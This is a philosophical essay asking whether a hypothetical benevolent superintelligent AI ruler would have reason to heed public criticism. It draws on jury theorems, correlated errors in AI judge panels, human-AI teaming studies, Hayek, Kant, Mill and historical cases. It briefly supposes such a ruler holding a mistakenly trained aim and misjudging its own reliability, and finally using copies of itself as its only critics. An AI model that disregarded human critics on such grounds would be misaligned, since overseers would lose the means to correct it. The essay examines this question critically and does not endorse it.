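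In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed dropping the requirement. In Pettigrew's reconstruction, a reasoner may take contradictory possibilities seriously until she finds the contradiction. Pettigrew imagines a logic student, Jonas, who has to say whether the formula "if *p*, then if *q* then *p*" is true in all circumstances. There are four combinations of truth and falsity for *p* and *q*, so there are sixteen possible sets of answers, and the formula is always true in only one of them. Jonas starts by giving that one a probability of 1/16. Each combination he works out doubles that probability, to 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 and finally 1, although he learns no new facts about the world.

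On this account, reasoning is formally very like gathering evidence, since both rule out possibilities. Pettigrew therefore extends the value of information to cover reasoning. An argument can then be worth something even to a ruler that already has every relevant fact. Science offers a larger example than Jonas. Physicists count some observations made before Einstein formulated relativity as support for it. They already had the observations but lacked the theory and the reasoning that connected the two.

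A superintelligence would still have things to work out, because any body of facts has endlessly many consequences and a finite machine can have drawn only some of them. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) offers a standard for how well such a machine might do, treating its beliefs as prices in a market. Each mathematical sentence is a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true, and a machine that gives a sentence a probability of 50% will buy or sell the share at 50 cents. The machine meets the standard, roughly, if no trader who uses a reasonably fast method and risks only limited losses could make unlimited profits from it over time. *Logical Induction* (2016), the fuller account of the same work, presents an algorithm that meets this standard. The algorithm learns to predict patterns of truth and falsehood in mathematics,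 often long before it has the resources to check the individual cases.

In this picture, a critic with a good argument is a trader who has noticed a wrong price. The standard rules out a critic who could go on beating the machine forever by some simple method, but it doesn't limit how wrong a price may be on any given day. Against a very good reasoner, the most people could hope for seems to be that one of them would occasionally be right about something it had not yet considered.

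### Finding an argument and checking it

Someone who thinks the ruler has little reason to heed public argument can accept all this and reply that the ruler would find such errors sooner by itself. It could check its own plans for double-counted water, and would find more of it in an hour than the public would in a year.

Some things are much harder to find than to check. A person who tries the primes in order needs 23 divisions to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051, but only one multiplication to check that 83 times 97 is the answer. The gap widens quickly as the numbers grow. Proofs are often similar, and a mathematician may spend years on one that a colleague can follow in an afternoon. This is a reason for the ruler to read what people write. It might need a long search to find a flaw, but almost no time to confirm the flaw once somebody had pointed to it. It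 would not need to know how reliable that person was, so the difficulty that Byun and Wilder found with advisers of unknown quality doesn't arise.

To find a useful pamphlet, the ruler also has to check a great many useless ones. If reading and checking each pamphlet costs it a penny, and one in 100,000 makes a sound point it had missed, then each new point costs £1,000. If its own search can find equally good points for £10 each, searching costs a hundredth as much. Searching more thoroughly also leaves fewer points for anyone else to make.

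Even so, a ruler that gets better value from its own search should still read pamphlets if they are worth the money. If a missed flaw in a dam would cost millions, it is worth spending £1,000 to find it, and a ruler that can afford both should do both. The reply succeeds only if reading pamphlets would take resources away from something more useful, or if the ruler's own search would have found everything in them anyway.

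People often can't work out what a new piece of information implies without being distracted from something else. In Pettigrew's example, a glazier counting the windows of the Chrysler Building overhears which way Madison Avenue runs. She could work out the direction of Park Avenue from this, but she would lose count, so she is right not to bother. A machine that can attend to many things at once would rarely have to make that choice, though a large enough number of public arguments might force it to.

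The second problem is more serious. If people consider the same possibilities as the ruler, only less well, their arguments add nothing. They help only if people consider possibilities the ruler doesn't. This is plausible, because people take up arguments for private reasons, and a woman whose house is about to be flooded may study one page of the plan for months. But the value of such arguments depends on whether the ruler's own search has gaps, and on whether it would know where they were.

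The comparison with proofs is also limited, because the arguments that are easiest to check are those that expose a slip in arithmetic, a contradiction or an overlooked implication, and a superintelligence would leave very few of these to find. An argument that the plan is unfair to tenants can't be checked by calculation. The ruler has to use its judgment, and if that judgment was flawed when it drew up the plan, it may still be flawed when it reads the objection.

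### How little is "little reason"?

A benevolent superintelligent ruler could have good reason to read every pamphlet the public writes, even if it expects the next one to change nothing, because the value of reading a pamphlet depends on the stakes as well as the chance that it changes a decision. If a successful dam is worth £100 million, hearing from the critic in the second row of the table is worth £8.4 million. If only one pamphlet in a million comes from a critic in his position, reading a pamphlet is still worth £8.40 on average, or 840 times the penny it costs.

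If the odds were one in a billion instead of one in a million, the same pamphlet would be worth less than a penny and the ruler shouldn't read it. So premise 2, that the ruler already has whatever an argument contains or can produce it with less effort, can't rest on the ruler's superiority alone. Its defenders also need an estimate of how often people would notice something the ruler had missed. That would happen less often with a much cleverer ruler, but we can't work out how often from its cleverness alone.

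The subjects could not easily make the estimate from outside either, because a ruler this able would hardly ever change a decision in response to an argument, even if it heeded them all. Someone could write to it all her life and never see a plan change, even though it had weighed every pamphlet on its merits.

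## Whether many people together know what the ruler does not

The critics of the dam came forward one at a time, and each knew far less than the ruler. But a public includes many critics, and people who each know little can sometimes be very reliable together. They might add something because there are many of them, because they think in different ways, or because each lives and works in a particular place.

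### Eighteen against one

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the classic argument that a large group can judge better than its individual members. His jury theorem applies when a group chooses between two answers, one of them correct, and each member has the same better-than-even chance of being right, independently of the others. The majority's chance of being right then rises as the group grows, and approaches certainty. *Jury Theorems* (2021), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, compares the members' votes to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. The more tosses there are, the more likely it is that most of them come out right. If each person is right 60% of the time, a majority of 11 people is right about 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98%.

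A ruler that is right far more often than anyone else should count for more than one vote. Nitzan and Paroush worked out how much more in 1982, in a result that *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) takes as its starting point. If the judges are independent, each vote should have a weight equal to the logarithm of the odds that the judge is right:

$$w = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Someone who is right 60% of the time has odds of 1.5 to 1 and a weight of 0.405. A ruler that is right 99.9% of the time has odds of 999 to 1 and a weight of 6.907, just over 17 times as much. So if both answers were equally likely to begin with, it takes 18 such people, all disagreeing with the ruler, to outweigh it. If the people disagree among themselves, only the margin between the two sides matters, so a vote of 59 to 41 against the ruler, a margin of 18, is enough.

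A village could therefore correct a ruler that makes one mistake in a thousand. A large enough country could do it even if its people knew almost nothing. If each person were right only 50.1% of the time, the correct side would need a lead of 1,727 people to outweigh the ruler, and among a million people it would lead by 2,000 on average. If real publics were like this, premise 2 of the case against heeding, that the ruler already has whatever people could tell it, could not be defended.

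### Mistakes that people share

In real publics, people's mistakes are not independent. Voters in a secret ballot don't influence one another, but they will make the same mistake if they have all read the same misleading report. The encyclopedia entry lists other shared causes of error, including a common language, common concepts, and distractions such as noise or heat.

Suppose everyone in the valley relies on one published survey, and surveys like it mislead one time in ten. When the survey misleads, nearly everybody is wrong, and adding more people makes a wrong majority more certain. Dietrich and Spiekermann proved a version of the jury theorem that allows for this. In their version, the majority still becomes more reliable as the group grows, but in this example its reliability can't exceed 90%.

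A million people who all reject the ruler's view then shift the odds against that view by a factor of 9, instead of by 1.5 multiplied by itself a million times. A ruler that was 99.9% sure from its own evidence would still be 99.1% sure after hearing them. If it had already read the survey, hearing them would give it no reason to change its confidence.

The same thing happens when people estimate a quantity. Say the ruler wants to know how many days a year floods close the valley road. Residents are as likely to guess too high as too low, and each guess has an error variance of 100, which means the squared error averages 100 and a typical guess is about 10 days out. If the errors are independent, the average of *n* people's guesses has an error variance of 100/*n*. But if every two people's errors have a correlation of 0.1, the variance of the average is 10 + 90/*n*, which stays above 10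 however many people guess.

| Residents averaged | Error variance if errors are independent | Error variance if errors correlate at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 10 | 19 |
| 100 | 1 | 10.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 10.009 |
| No limit | 0 | 10 |

At this slight correlation of 0.1, an unlimited crowd is only as good as ten independent people. In general, the limit is one divided by the correlation. The 0.1 is only an illustration, but researchers have measured actual correlations in panels of AI language models used to judge text. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the errors of nine models had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with the fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. In *RoPoLL* (2026), the correlations between 13 models ranged from 0.49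 to 0.71, depending on the test, so even an unlimited panel of such models would be equivalent to only 1.4 to 2 independent judges. A ruler could not easily replace a varied public with a large committee of similar AIs.

How much weight should the ruler give the crowd? The method goes back to Bates and Granger in 1969, according to the review *Forecast combinations* (2022), and consists of choosing the weights that make the combined error as small as possible. Let *v* be the variance of the ruler's error, *w* that of the crowd's average, and *c* their covariance, which measures how far the two errors go together. If the crowd gets weight *a* and the ruler the rest, the variance of the combined estimate is

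$$a^2w + (1-a)^2v + 2a(1-a)c$$

and this is smallest when

$$a = \frac{v-c}{v+w-2c}$$

Suppose the ruler's own estimate has a variance of 1 and its error is unrelated to the crowd's. Then *v* is 1, *w* is 10 and *c* is 0, so the ruler should give the crowd's estimate 1/11 of the weight, or about 9%. If the ruler's estimate is 30 days and the crowd's is 41, the ruler should settle on 31. This lowers the variance of its error from 1 to 0.91. The gain is small, but it comes from people whose individual guesses are about ten times as far off as the ruler's.

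If the crowd's estimate is a noisy copy of the ruler's (a garbling), then *c* equals *v* and the crowd's weight is zero. Even if the crowd copies no one, its weight falls to zero once the correlation between the two errors reaches the ruler's typical error divided by the crowd's. In the example this is 1 divided by 3.16, or 0.32. If the ruler were ten times as accurate, a correlation of 0.03 would be enough. So the more accurate the ruler is, the less its errors have to correlate with the crowd's before the crowd's average is no use to the ruler.

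With more overlap than that, the weight becomes negative, and the ruler should move its estimate away from the crowd's. If an old map exaggerates the flooding and has misled the residents more than the ruler, a high guess from the residents suggests that the map has pushed both estimates up. The ruler can use the crowd's guess to measure their common mistake if it knows how much the two have in common, but it would hardly be taking the crowd's advice.

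Public argument can make people's judgments overlap more. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014) notes that when people see one another's predictions, their predictions become more alike and the crowd can become less accurate. A ruler that wanted only a good average should ask everyone separately, before they had read any public arguments.

A pamphlet, however, contains reasons, which a guess or a vote does not. Argument makes the average of a crowd's opinions unreliable, but it lets a careful reader see what those opinions are based on. If a thousand people vote against the reservoir, the ruler can't tell whether they made separate observations or all heard one rumour. If they also explain themselves, it may be able to trace 990 of the objections to a single newspaper article, count that article once, and examine the other ten closely.

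### Different places to get stuck

Even if people knew no facts the ruler lacked, they might help it by thinking about the same facts differently. Lu Hong and Scott Page made the best-known case for this in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). They argued, in what Page later summarized as "diversity trumps ability", that a team drawn at random from a varied pool of problem solvers can do better than a team of the pool's best individual performers.

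An example with numbers from *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) shows how this could work. Suppose there are four possible designs for the reservoir, A, B, C and D, worth 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1. The ruler can improve A to B and C to D, but sees no way to improve B. A farmer can improve B to C, but cannot improve A or C. Starting from each design in turn, the ruler ends up with an average value of 0.75 and the farmer with 0.69, so the ruler is the better designer. Yet if they start from A, the ruler alone reaches only B, and the farmer alone stays at A. Together they reach D, because the ruler moves from A to B, the farmer from B to C, and the ruler from C to D.

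So a weaker thinker can help a stronger one, but Hong and Page's theorem takes this help as an assumption: wherever one solver gets stuck short of the best answer, another in the pool can make progress. In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson pointed out that, technicalities aside, the theorem contains little else. The "diverse" group is so large that it almost certainly includes every solver in the pool, and the assumptions guarantee that all of them together succeed. The "able" group consists of identical copies of the best solver, which by assumption sometimes fails. Thompson also found that the theorem is false as Hong and Page stated it, because if two designs are equally good, the solvers can go back and forth between them and never reach the best one.

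Hong and Page also ran a computer simulation in which solvers searched a ring of 2,000 numbered positions for the one with the highest value. Each solver used its own three step lengths between 1 and 20, which makes 6,840 possible solvers. Ten random solvers did better than the ten best. Thompson repeated the simulation and got the same result, but groups whose members were as different as possible did worse than a typical random group. She concluded that the advantage came from randomness, which computer scientists have long used to improve searches. A replication, *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, concluded more mildly that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that the models give no reliable evidence of when.

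Thompson also remarked that no group could beat a solver that checked all 2,000 positions. For small problems, a superintelligent ruler would be such a solver. But nobody can check every possible policy for a country, so the ruler may well have its own design B, a plan it can't see how to improve. The theorem assumes that at least one of the ruler's subjects could improve that plan, so it can't be used to show that any of them could.

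The political theorist Hélène Landemore based a defence of democracy on Hong and Page's work. She argues that citizens can together make better decisions than a few experts because they think in many different ways. Romaniega objects that she misstates the theorem's requirements, one of which is that everyone ranks the possible outcomes in the same way. People in a political dispute seldom do. He also proves a theorem without the unlimited copies, in which ability beats diversity. He still counts diversity as one of several important factors, and Landemore's general idea could be right even if Hong and Page's theorem doesn't support it.

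But her opponents are human experts. Rost observes that her argument assumes minds that share a basic architecture, and that nobody has worked out whether it extends to other kinds of mind. A mind very unlike ours should get stuck in different places from us, which improves the farmer's chances of helping. But the farmer can improve design B only if she can understand it, and she may not know where to start with a plan that has ten thousand interlocking parts. She seems most likely to help where the plan depends on something she can understand as well as the ruler can, such as which of two tracks a tractor can climb in winter.

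### What happens when people work with AI

Experiments on people working with AI systems offer some evidence about how often a weaker partner helps. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone gathered 106 such experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, for *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, a person and an AI together did better than the person alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) highlights a split in these results. When the person was better than the AI, the two together did better than the person alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, they did worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

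Those studies mostly used older kinds of AI, but newer studies show the same general pattern. For *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents find and analyse 420 newer papers on generative AI. Working with AI improved people's results by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people working with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

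The losses in these studies must come from how people and AI combined their views, because by Good's theorem, free information can't be expected to make decisions worse if the decider uses it properly. Research in this field has concentrated on AI that advises a person, who can then overrule a better judge, like the amateur with a veto over Magnus Carlsen. A superintelligent ruler would be far stronger than any AI in these studies, which looks bad for the public, but the ruler would decide and the people would advise. Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results where people and AI had divided the work, though they could not establish that the division caused them.

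*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) sets out the conditions under which a human and a machine together outperform either one alone. To outperform the AI, the combination must correct the AI's wrong answers more often than it spoils the right ones. A ruler might make 100,000 decisions and get 100 of them wrong. If the public objected to half of the mistakes and to 1% of the correct decisions, 50 objections would be good and 999 would be bad. If the ruler obeyed them all, it would end up with 949 more mistakes. If it heeded them by reviewing those 1,049 decisions, it could correct up to 50 mistakes and spoil nothing, as long as it could tell which objections were good.

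Campagner and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a fixed rule based only on each side's overall accuracy generally can't achieve this. The ruler has to consider the particular case, so the objector's reasons are more useful to it than her vote.

Seven clinical case studies also showed a "dominance trap". Where the AI had a large advantage, people corrected it less, and it kept mistakes they might have caught. People who have hardly ever been right against the ruler might likewise stop objecting. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a re-analysis of the 2024 data, suggests that telling people how things turned out and explaining the AI's advice to them could partly solve this problem. If the same holds for a ruler, it could get better criticism by publishing its reasons and results.

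When a person rightly contradicts an algorithm, researchers have long called it a "broken leg" case, after an example from the psychologist Paul Meehl. A formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but an acquaintance knows that he has just broken his leg. She can correct the prediction because she has seen him, even if she is no cleverer than the formula and thinks in an ordinary way.

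### The man on the spot

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that practically everyone has useful knowledge that others lack. Someone may know of an idle machine, a ship sailing half empty, or a property that will be available only briefly. Hayek thought such knowledge could not reach a central planner as statistics, because statistics lump together things that differ in place, quality and other ways that may matter to the decision.

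Hayek's point was a strong objection to planners who worked from printed forms. A superintelligent ruler would have much less need to lump things together, since it could keep a separate record of every machine and every ship. The point would still apply to anything nobody had recorded and to records that had gone out of date.

Hayek wanted to leave decisions to the "man on the spot", who would learn from prices, rather than public argument, what he needed to know about everywhere else. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and people use less of it, and hardly any of them need to know why, let alone debate it. If Hayek is right even about a superintelligent ruler, the ruler should let people decide many things for themselves. That would make use of what they know without anyone having to argue in public.

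The American philosopher John Dewey gave discussion a larger part. He wrote in 1927 that the wearer of a shoe knows best that it pinches, and where, even if the shoemaker is the best judge of how to mend it. Experts who become a class apart lose touch with the needs they are supposed to serve, and in his view they then stop being wise. He valued elections largely for the discussion that comes before them, because it brings people's troubles to light. The residents of the valley might each put up with a bad road for years, and realise that it was the fault of a policy only when one of them complained in print and the others recognised the problem. (Whether people also know best what they want is a separate question.)

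The best-known case of experts ignoring the people affected comes from the fells of Cumbria, in north-west England. In May 1986, a few weeks after the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station, the agriculture ministry found lamb there with radioactive caesium 50% above the official limit. On 20 June it banned farmers in parts of Cumbria and north Wales from moving or slaughtering their sheep for three weeks. Together with similar restrictions in Scotland, the ban affected over 4 million sheep on about 9,000 farms, roughly a fifth of the British flock, according to *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*. The last restrictions ended in 2012.

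The scientists had relied on a false model of how caesium behaves in upland soils. They also set up a field experiment with sheep confined to plots. The farmers warned them that penned sheep would be no guide to sheep on the open hills, but the scientists ignored the advice, according to Times Higher Education's *Woolly thinking in the field*. In *Misunderstood misunderstanding*, the sociologist Brian Wynne concluded from his study of the farmers that people's acceptance of what scientists tell them depends on their trust in the institutions involved, and that this trust depends on their social relationships and identities.

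The scientists' two mistakes have different implications for a superintelligent ruler. Correcting the model of the soil required better chemistry, which the farmers could not have supplied. The farmers did know about the problem with the pens, from a lifetime of working with sheep. But a superintelligence would have read everything written about hill farming, and might well have thought of that problem without them. The case is good evidence that capable experts can miss what local people know, but weaker evidence that a far more capable mind would miss it too.

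The Cumbrian farmers were also specialists, though they had no formal qualifications. Most people who object to a policy have no such experience of its subject, so a ruler could not assume that every objector knows as much as the farmers did. Still, most policies affect somebody's trade, and the ruler may not know in advance whose.

### Sensors, polls and records

Someone who thinks the ruler does not need public argument might reply that it could find out about the sheep directly. It could put a collar on every animal and a probe in every field, poll the farmers weekly, and go through their accounts.

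The 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic in Cumbria, which led to a mass slaughter of livestock, also provides a test of this reply. *The Health and Social Consequences of the 2001 Foot and Mouth Epidemic* includes an interview with a local person connected with farming, who said that officials went round in helicopters in May looking for half a million sheep that did not exist. They had taken their total from a count made in June two years earlier, and there are far more sheep in June than in the middle of lambing. Local people tried to explain this, but the officials "wouldn't have it". This is one person's account, and another comment in the same study credits the army with making good use of local knowledge.

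The officials mistakenly trusted their records over both the evidence from their helicopters and what the locals told them. A ruler with better instruments would have counted the sheep, so the reply works well against this example. It works less well where nobody has thought to measure the right thing. A soil probe can detect caesium, but it can't show that penned sheep are a poor guide to free ones. A poll is limited to the pollster's questions, while someone who writes a pamphlet chooses her own subject and may raise a matter that nobody had thought to measure.

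The ruler could get round this too, by interviewing people privately. It could talk to every farmer in the country on the same afternoon, for as long as each of them liked, and let them choose the subject. It could even ask each farmer's neighbours whether they agreed with his claims. Heeding what its subjects said in private would give it most of what Hayek, Dewey and Wynne thought central authorities lacked, without its having to heed their public arguments.

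Private interviews are useful only if people are candid in them. In *Now Out of Never* (1991), the economist Timur Kuran studied what happens when people misrepresent what they want because of social pressure, which he calls "preference falsification". In one of his examples, ten people differ in how much open opposition they need to see before they will join it. One protests whatever the others do. Two will join once 20% of the group is protesting, one at 30%, one at 40%, and so on up to 80%, and the last joins only if everyone does. The protest therefore stops at one person. But if one of the two people waiting for 20% becomes a little braver and needs only 10%, he joins the first protester. That brings in the other person waiting for 20%, then the one waiting for 30%, and so on until nine of the ten are protesting, although hardly anyone's private opinion has changed. Even a complete record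 of what these people had done in public would have given little warning.

Kuran applied this model to the revolutions of 1989. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had some 90,000 full-time employees and even more informers in a country of about 16 million people. In the local elections of May 1989, almost 99% of voters officially supported the ruling party's list. The Berlin Wall opened that November, and in a free election the following March the party's successor won 16% of the vote. In a survey Kuran cites, 76% of East Germans said the revolution had taken them completely by surprise.

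Officials had rigged the count in May, so votes alone did not produce the 99%, and the Stasi's reports had described widespread discontent. But informers could not discover how many people would march if others did, because the people themselves didn't know.

A benevolent ruler would not imprison its critics, so its subjects would have less to fear. But they could not easily verify its benevolence, and many might be careful about what they said to something with so much power over them. Others might stop offering their views, because writing a pamphlet or giving a thoughtful interview takes an evening, and someone who believes that neither can change anything has little reason to do it. The dominance trap suggests that people could stop contributing even without fear. A ruler that wanted to keep learning from people would then have a reason to let good arguments publicly change its decisions,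 even when the improvement barely justified the effort.

Kuran's theory also gives the ruler a reason to prefer private channels. People face pressure from neighbours and colleagues as well as from governments, so they may be more honest in an anonymous interview than in a signed pamphlet. But a ruler that could recognise almost anyone from a page of their prose would find it hard to convince people that they were anonymous. Its subjects would have to judge how safe it was to speak candidly in private by looking at what happened to its public critics.

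## Whether the ruler could find its own errors without human critics

The calculations so far have treated the ruler's accuracy as known. If it is right 99.9% of the time, it takes 18 independent dissenters, each right 60% of the time, to outweigh it. But suppose the ruler believes it is this reliable when it is right only 95% of the time on questions about farmland. Eight such dissenters should then be enough. If twelve people object, the ruler will calculate correctly from its mistaken estimate and overrule them when it should have given way.

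Premise 2, that the ruler already has whatever an argument contains, has the same problem, because the ruler itself would normally apply it. The ruler could check its opinion of itself against observable results, such as whether a dam leaks. This would be harder for questions nobody can ever settle, such as whether the people of the valley would have been happier if it had left them alone.

### Thinking in company

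Kant's doubts about whether anyone can check his own thinking went beyond his remark that rulers are human. In *What Does It Mean to Orient Oneself in Thinking?* (1786), he asked how much and how correctly people would think if they did not think in community with others and exchange thoughts with them. He concluded, in a passage quoted in *Becoming Pluralists* (Lenczewska, 2021), that a power which stops people from communicating their thoughts publicly also takes away their freedom to think.

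In *Critique of the Public Sphere*, Hammer reconstructs the reasoning from the *Critique of Pure Reason* and Kant's lectures on logic. Kant distinguished conviction, which rests on grounds that would count for anyone, from persuasion, which comes from something in the person, such as a habit or a wish. Someone attached to a theory finds it probable and mistakes his attachment for evidence. He can't tell the difference by examining himself, so he has to see whether his grounds have the same effect on other people. Kant called someone who thinks he can do without this test a logical egoist. In the preface to his *Anthropology from a Pragmatic Point of View* (1798), he added that self-observation is difficult because a person does not observe himself while his incentives are active, and by the time he does, they are at rest.

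On Hammer's account, other people's agreement is evidence for a judgment because people have different private influences and share only the subject they are discussing. If they still agree, the subject probably explains why. Kant did not think this agreement proved the judgment true. Failing to convince others can be more useful, since it may reveal an influence the thinker had not noticed.

Kant traced these influences to imitation, custom and inclination. A machine might have none of these in their human form, but its training could still leave it with leanings that nobody intended and that it couldn't notice by examining itself. People are an imperfect test of such a mind, though, because they may reject its argument when they can't follow it, which would presumably happen often.

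Kant also allowed a substitute for real critics: a thinker can imagine himself in other people's place and compare his judgment with their possible judgments. A superintelligence could do this for each resident of the valley, but it would have to use the same judgment it was testing. If it wrongly took the residents' attachment to their homes for mere nostalgia, the residents it imagined would object only out of nostalgia, and it could easily answer them without discovering its mistake.

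### Why Kant did not want philosophers to be kings

In 1795 Kant proposed a peace treaty between states with one secret clause, the *Secret Article for Perpetual Peace*, which requires states armed for war to consult philosophers about the conditions of peace. A government supposed to have the utmost wisdom would find it humiliating to ask its subjects for instruction, so it asks them tacitly, by letting them publish. Zhao (2025) interprets this in *Kant on the Political Obligation of Philosophers* as the first of three steps towards a republic, in which rulers later extend this freedom to all citizens and finally give up their power to make law.

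Kant wanted philosophers to get a hearing, but not preference over the state's lawyers. He did not want them to become kings, because having power "inevitably corrupts the untrammeled judgment of reason". This worry is different from the one about ignorance in *Theory and Practice*, since Kant expected a philosopher who became king to judge worse even though he would know as much as before. A superintelligent ruler is close to a philosopher-king, so the objection applies to it however much it knows.

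Kant did not explain how power does this, but the English philosopher John Stuart Mill suggested one way in *On Liberty* (1859). Mill wrote that absolute princes, and others used to unlimited deference, usually feel completely confident of their opinions on nearly every subject, while people who sometimes hear their opinions disputed are less sure of themselves. This could happen even to a ruler without greed or vanity. If it learned partly from how people responded to it, and everyone habitually deferred, it would get very little warning of its mistakes. Other kinds of corruption, such as a king's fear of losing his throne, need motives that a benevolent AI might not have, so Kant's "inevitably" seems too strong for a machine.

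### Errors that intelligence does not remove

Imagine a thermometer that reads two degrees too high. Someone who takes a thousand readings and averages them will get a very precise figure that is still two degrees too high. If *b* is the constant error, σ the typical random error of one reading and *n* the number of readings, then

$$\text{expected squared error} = b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

If each reading has a random error of one degree, the average of the thousand readings has an expected squared error of 4.001. A single reading from a cheaper thermometer, with a random error of 1.5 degrees but no constant error, has an expected squared error of 2.25.

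More information reduces ignorance, and an intelligent ruler gets more out of the information it has. But bias is a systematic error, which more information does not necessarily reduce. A clever ruler can look for its biases, for example by comparing its forecasts with what happened or by hiding from itself the names of the people it is judging. However, it has to suspect a bias before it can design a test for it, and some biases affect how it interprets the results. Mill held that people correct their mistakes through discussion as well as experience, because very few facts are clear without discussion. If the families who left the valley fall ill more often, the ruler might blame their age when the cause was the move.

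A ruler can also have a mistaken aim. Suppose its builders wanted it to make people's lives go well but trained it to raise their incomes. It might flood the valley because the residents earn so little there, and more intelligence would only make it better at raising incomes. A benevolent ruler has a clear reason to welcome critics of its biases, since it wants to know what its plans will do. But it will listen to critics of its aim only if it sees the aim as a fallible attempt to describe what is good for people.

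### Does ignoring people assume infallibility?

Mill argued that people who silence an opinion because they are sure it is false treat their own certainty as absolute certainty. He considered the objection that governments already act on fallible judgment when they impose taxes and fight wars, so they may also suppress opinions they believe to be harmful. He answered that presuming an opinion true because nobody has managed to refute it is very different from assuming it true in order to prevent anyone from refuting it. In his view, people are justified in acting on an opinion because others are free to contradict it.

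Mill accused censors of deciding a question for other people without letting them hear the other side. A ruler that lets people publish their criticism but ignores it doesn't do this. Mill's defense of free discussion still counts against it, though, because the ruler can't say that its plan for a dam has survived criticism if no criticism could have stopped it. The wise man in *On Liberty* earns his confidence by listening to everything people can say against him and learning from whatever is just.

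People can ignore things without thinking themselves infallible. Someone who throws away advertising leaflets unread assumes only that few of them contain anything he needs. The ruler could take the same view of pamphlets, and could support it by studying a random thousand and finding nothing new. That would be reasonable evidence that it wasn't missing many facts, but poor evidence about bias, because the ruler would be judging the pamphlets itself. If it stopped heeding argument altogether because of this test, it would be assuming that its ability to recognise a good objection was almost infallible.

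### The miller Arnold

Frederick the Great failed to recognise a good objection in 1779, when he was trying to protect a poor man. A miller named Arnold petitioned him, complaining that the nobleman Gersdorf had diverted the stream to make a pond, left the mill short of water and still demanded full rent. When Arnold could not pay, the local court ordered the mill sold, and the high court in Berlin upheld the order.

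*Frederick II's Idea of Fairness and the Independence of the Judiciary* (Naka 2004, in Japanese) reconstructs the case from the memoirs of Christian Wilhelm von Dohm, a Prussian diplomat who admired the king, and from the documents Dohm printed with them. Frederick asked a colonel to investigate, and the colonel left the work to a military judge. According to Dohm, the local court had once disbarred this judge for misconduct, and he wanted revenge. His report supported the miller.

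Frederick believed that the judges had favoured a nobleman over a peasant. On 11 December he dismissed his chancellor, jailed the Berlin judges and ordered the arrest of the local ones. He had the newspapers print his reasons, which were that the poorest peasant is as much a human being as the king, that everyone is equal before the law, and that unjust judges are more dangerous than a gang of thieves. He then ordered an official inquiry and told the investigators beforehand that the judges should at least lose their posts and go to prison.

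Ten judges reported on 26 December that their colleagues had done nothing wrong. Arnold's landlord was another nobleman, Count Schmettau, and Arnold had been behind with his rent since 1773. Gersdorf had a documented right to use his pond, which had existed since at least 1566, and nobody had proved that the mill lacked water. The responsible minister, Zedlitz, agreed with the report and refused the king's order to convict. Frederick decided that the lawyers were protecting one another. On 1 January he let two of the accused go, sentenced the other six to dismissal and a year in a fortress, and ordered them to help compensate the miller.

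People of every rank had visited the dismissed chancellor the day after he lost his post. Dohm praised the king's passion for justice, but thought he was wrong to keep his opinion after courts and ministers had unanimously rejected it, and more wrong to act while intoxicated with it. Frederick himself may have come to doubt his opinion. He released the six men early, in September 1780, and did not make them pay, though he never publicly withdrew the judgment. His successor cleared them in 1786 and blamed the judgment on false reports. *Power and Law in Enlightened Absolutism* (Kuhli 2013) calls the affair a legal scandal and the king's accusation mistaken. It also reports that Carl Gottlieb Svarez, who drafted most of Prussia's new legal code, taught the crown prince that a king's interventions in lawsuits should not be legally binding, partly because the king might be wrong.

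Until 26 December, Frederick's mistake came largely from relying on a false report. After that he had the facts in a long document, although nobody knows how much of it he read. If he thought judges would clear their colleagues, guilty or not, he could learn nothing from their verdict. But he could have checked their evidence without trusting them, by sending for the document of 1566.

A superintelligence would have checked the pond, and it would be unlikely to have reasoned, as Frederick did, that because courts should ignore rank, a peasant who lost to a nobleman must have been wronged. But a low opinion of a whole class of critics could more easily survive greater intelligence, because a ruler who holds it sees little reason to examine their objections. A ruler much cleverer than its subjects would also have a better excuse for that opinion than Frederick had.

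The case is also awkward for Kant, who wrote in the secret article that lawyers are tempted to throw the sword of justice into the scales when the scales don't sink the way they want. Here it was the king who used force, after the lawyers had argued from documents. The king's best critics were experts in his own service, while the crowd at the chancellor's door could not have told him anything about the pond.

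### Copies and other AIs as critics

A superintelligent ruler could create as many expert critics as it liked by copying itself. It could have a thousand copies attack a reservoir plan, much as the Catholic Church, in Mill's example, listens to a devil's advocate before it makes anyone a saint. The copies would understand every part of the plan and finish within hours. If they could find every error that people would find, the ruler would not need human critics to check its plans.

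Copies of the ruler would be good at catching slips. If each copy has a one-in-ten chance of overlooking that a sum counts the same water twice, and their lapses are independent, three copies will all miss the error only once in a thousand times. But they would be bad at catching a fault that the original had before it was copied. Kant's reason for trusting agreement is that people judging the same subject have different private influences, and this does not apply to copies, which share those influences. Giving the copies different instructions or information would help with some faults, but they would all still have learned what counts as a good reason from the same training.

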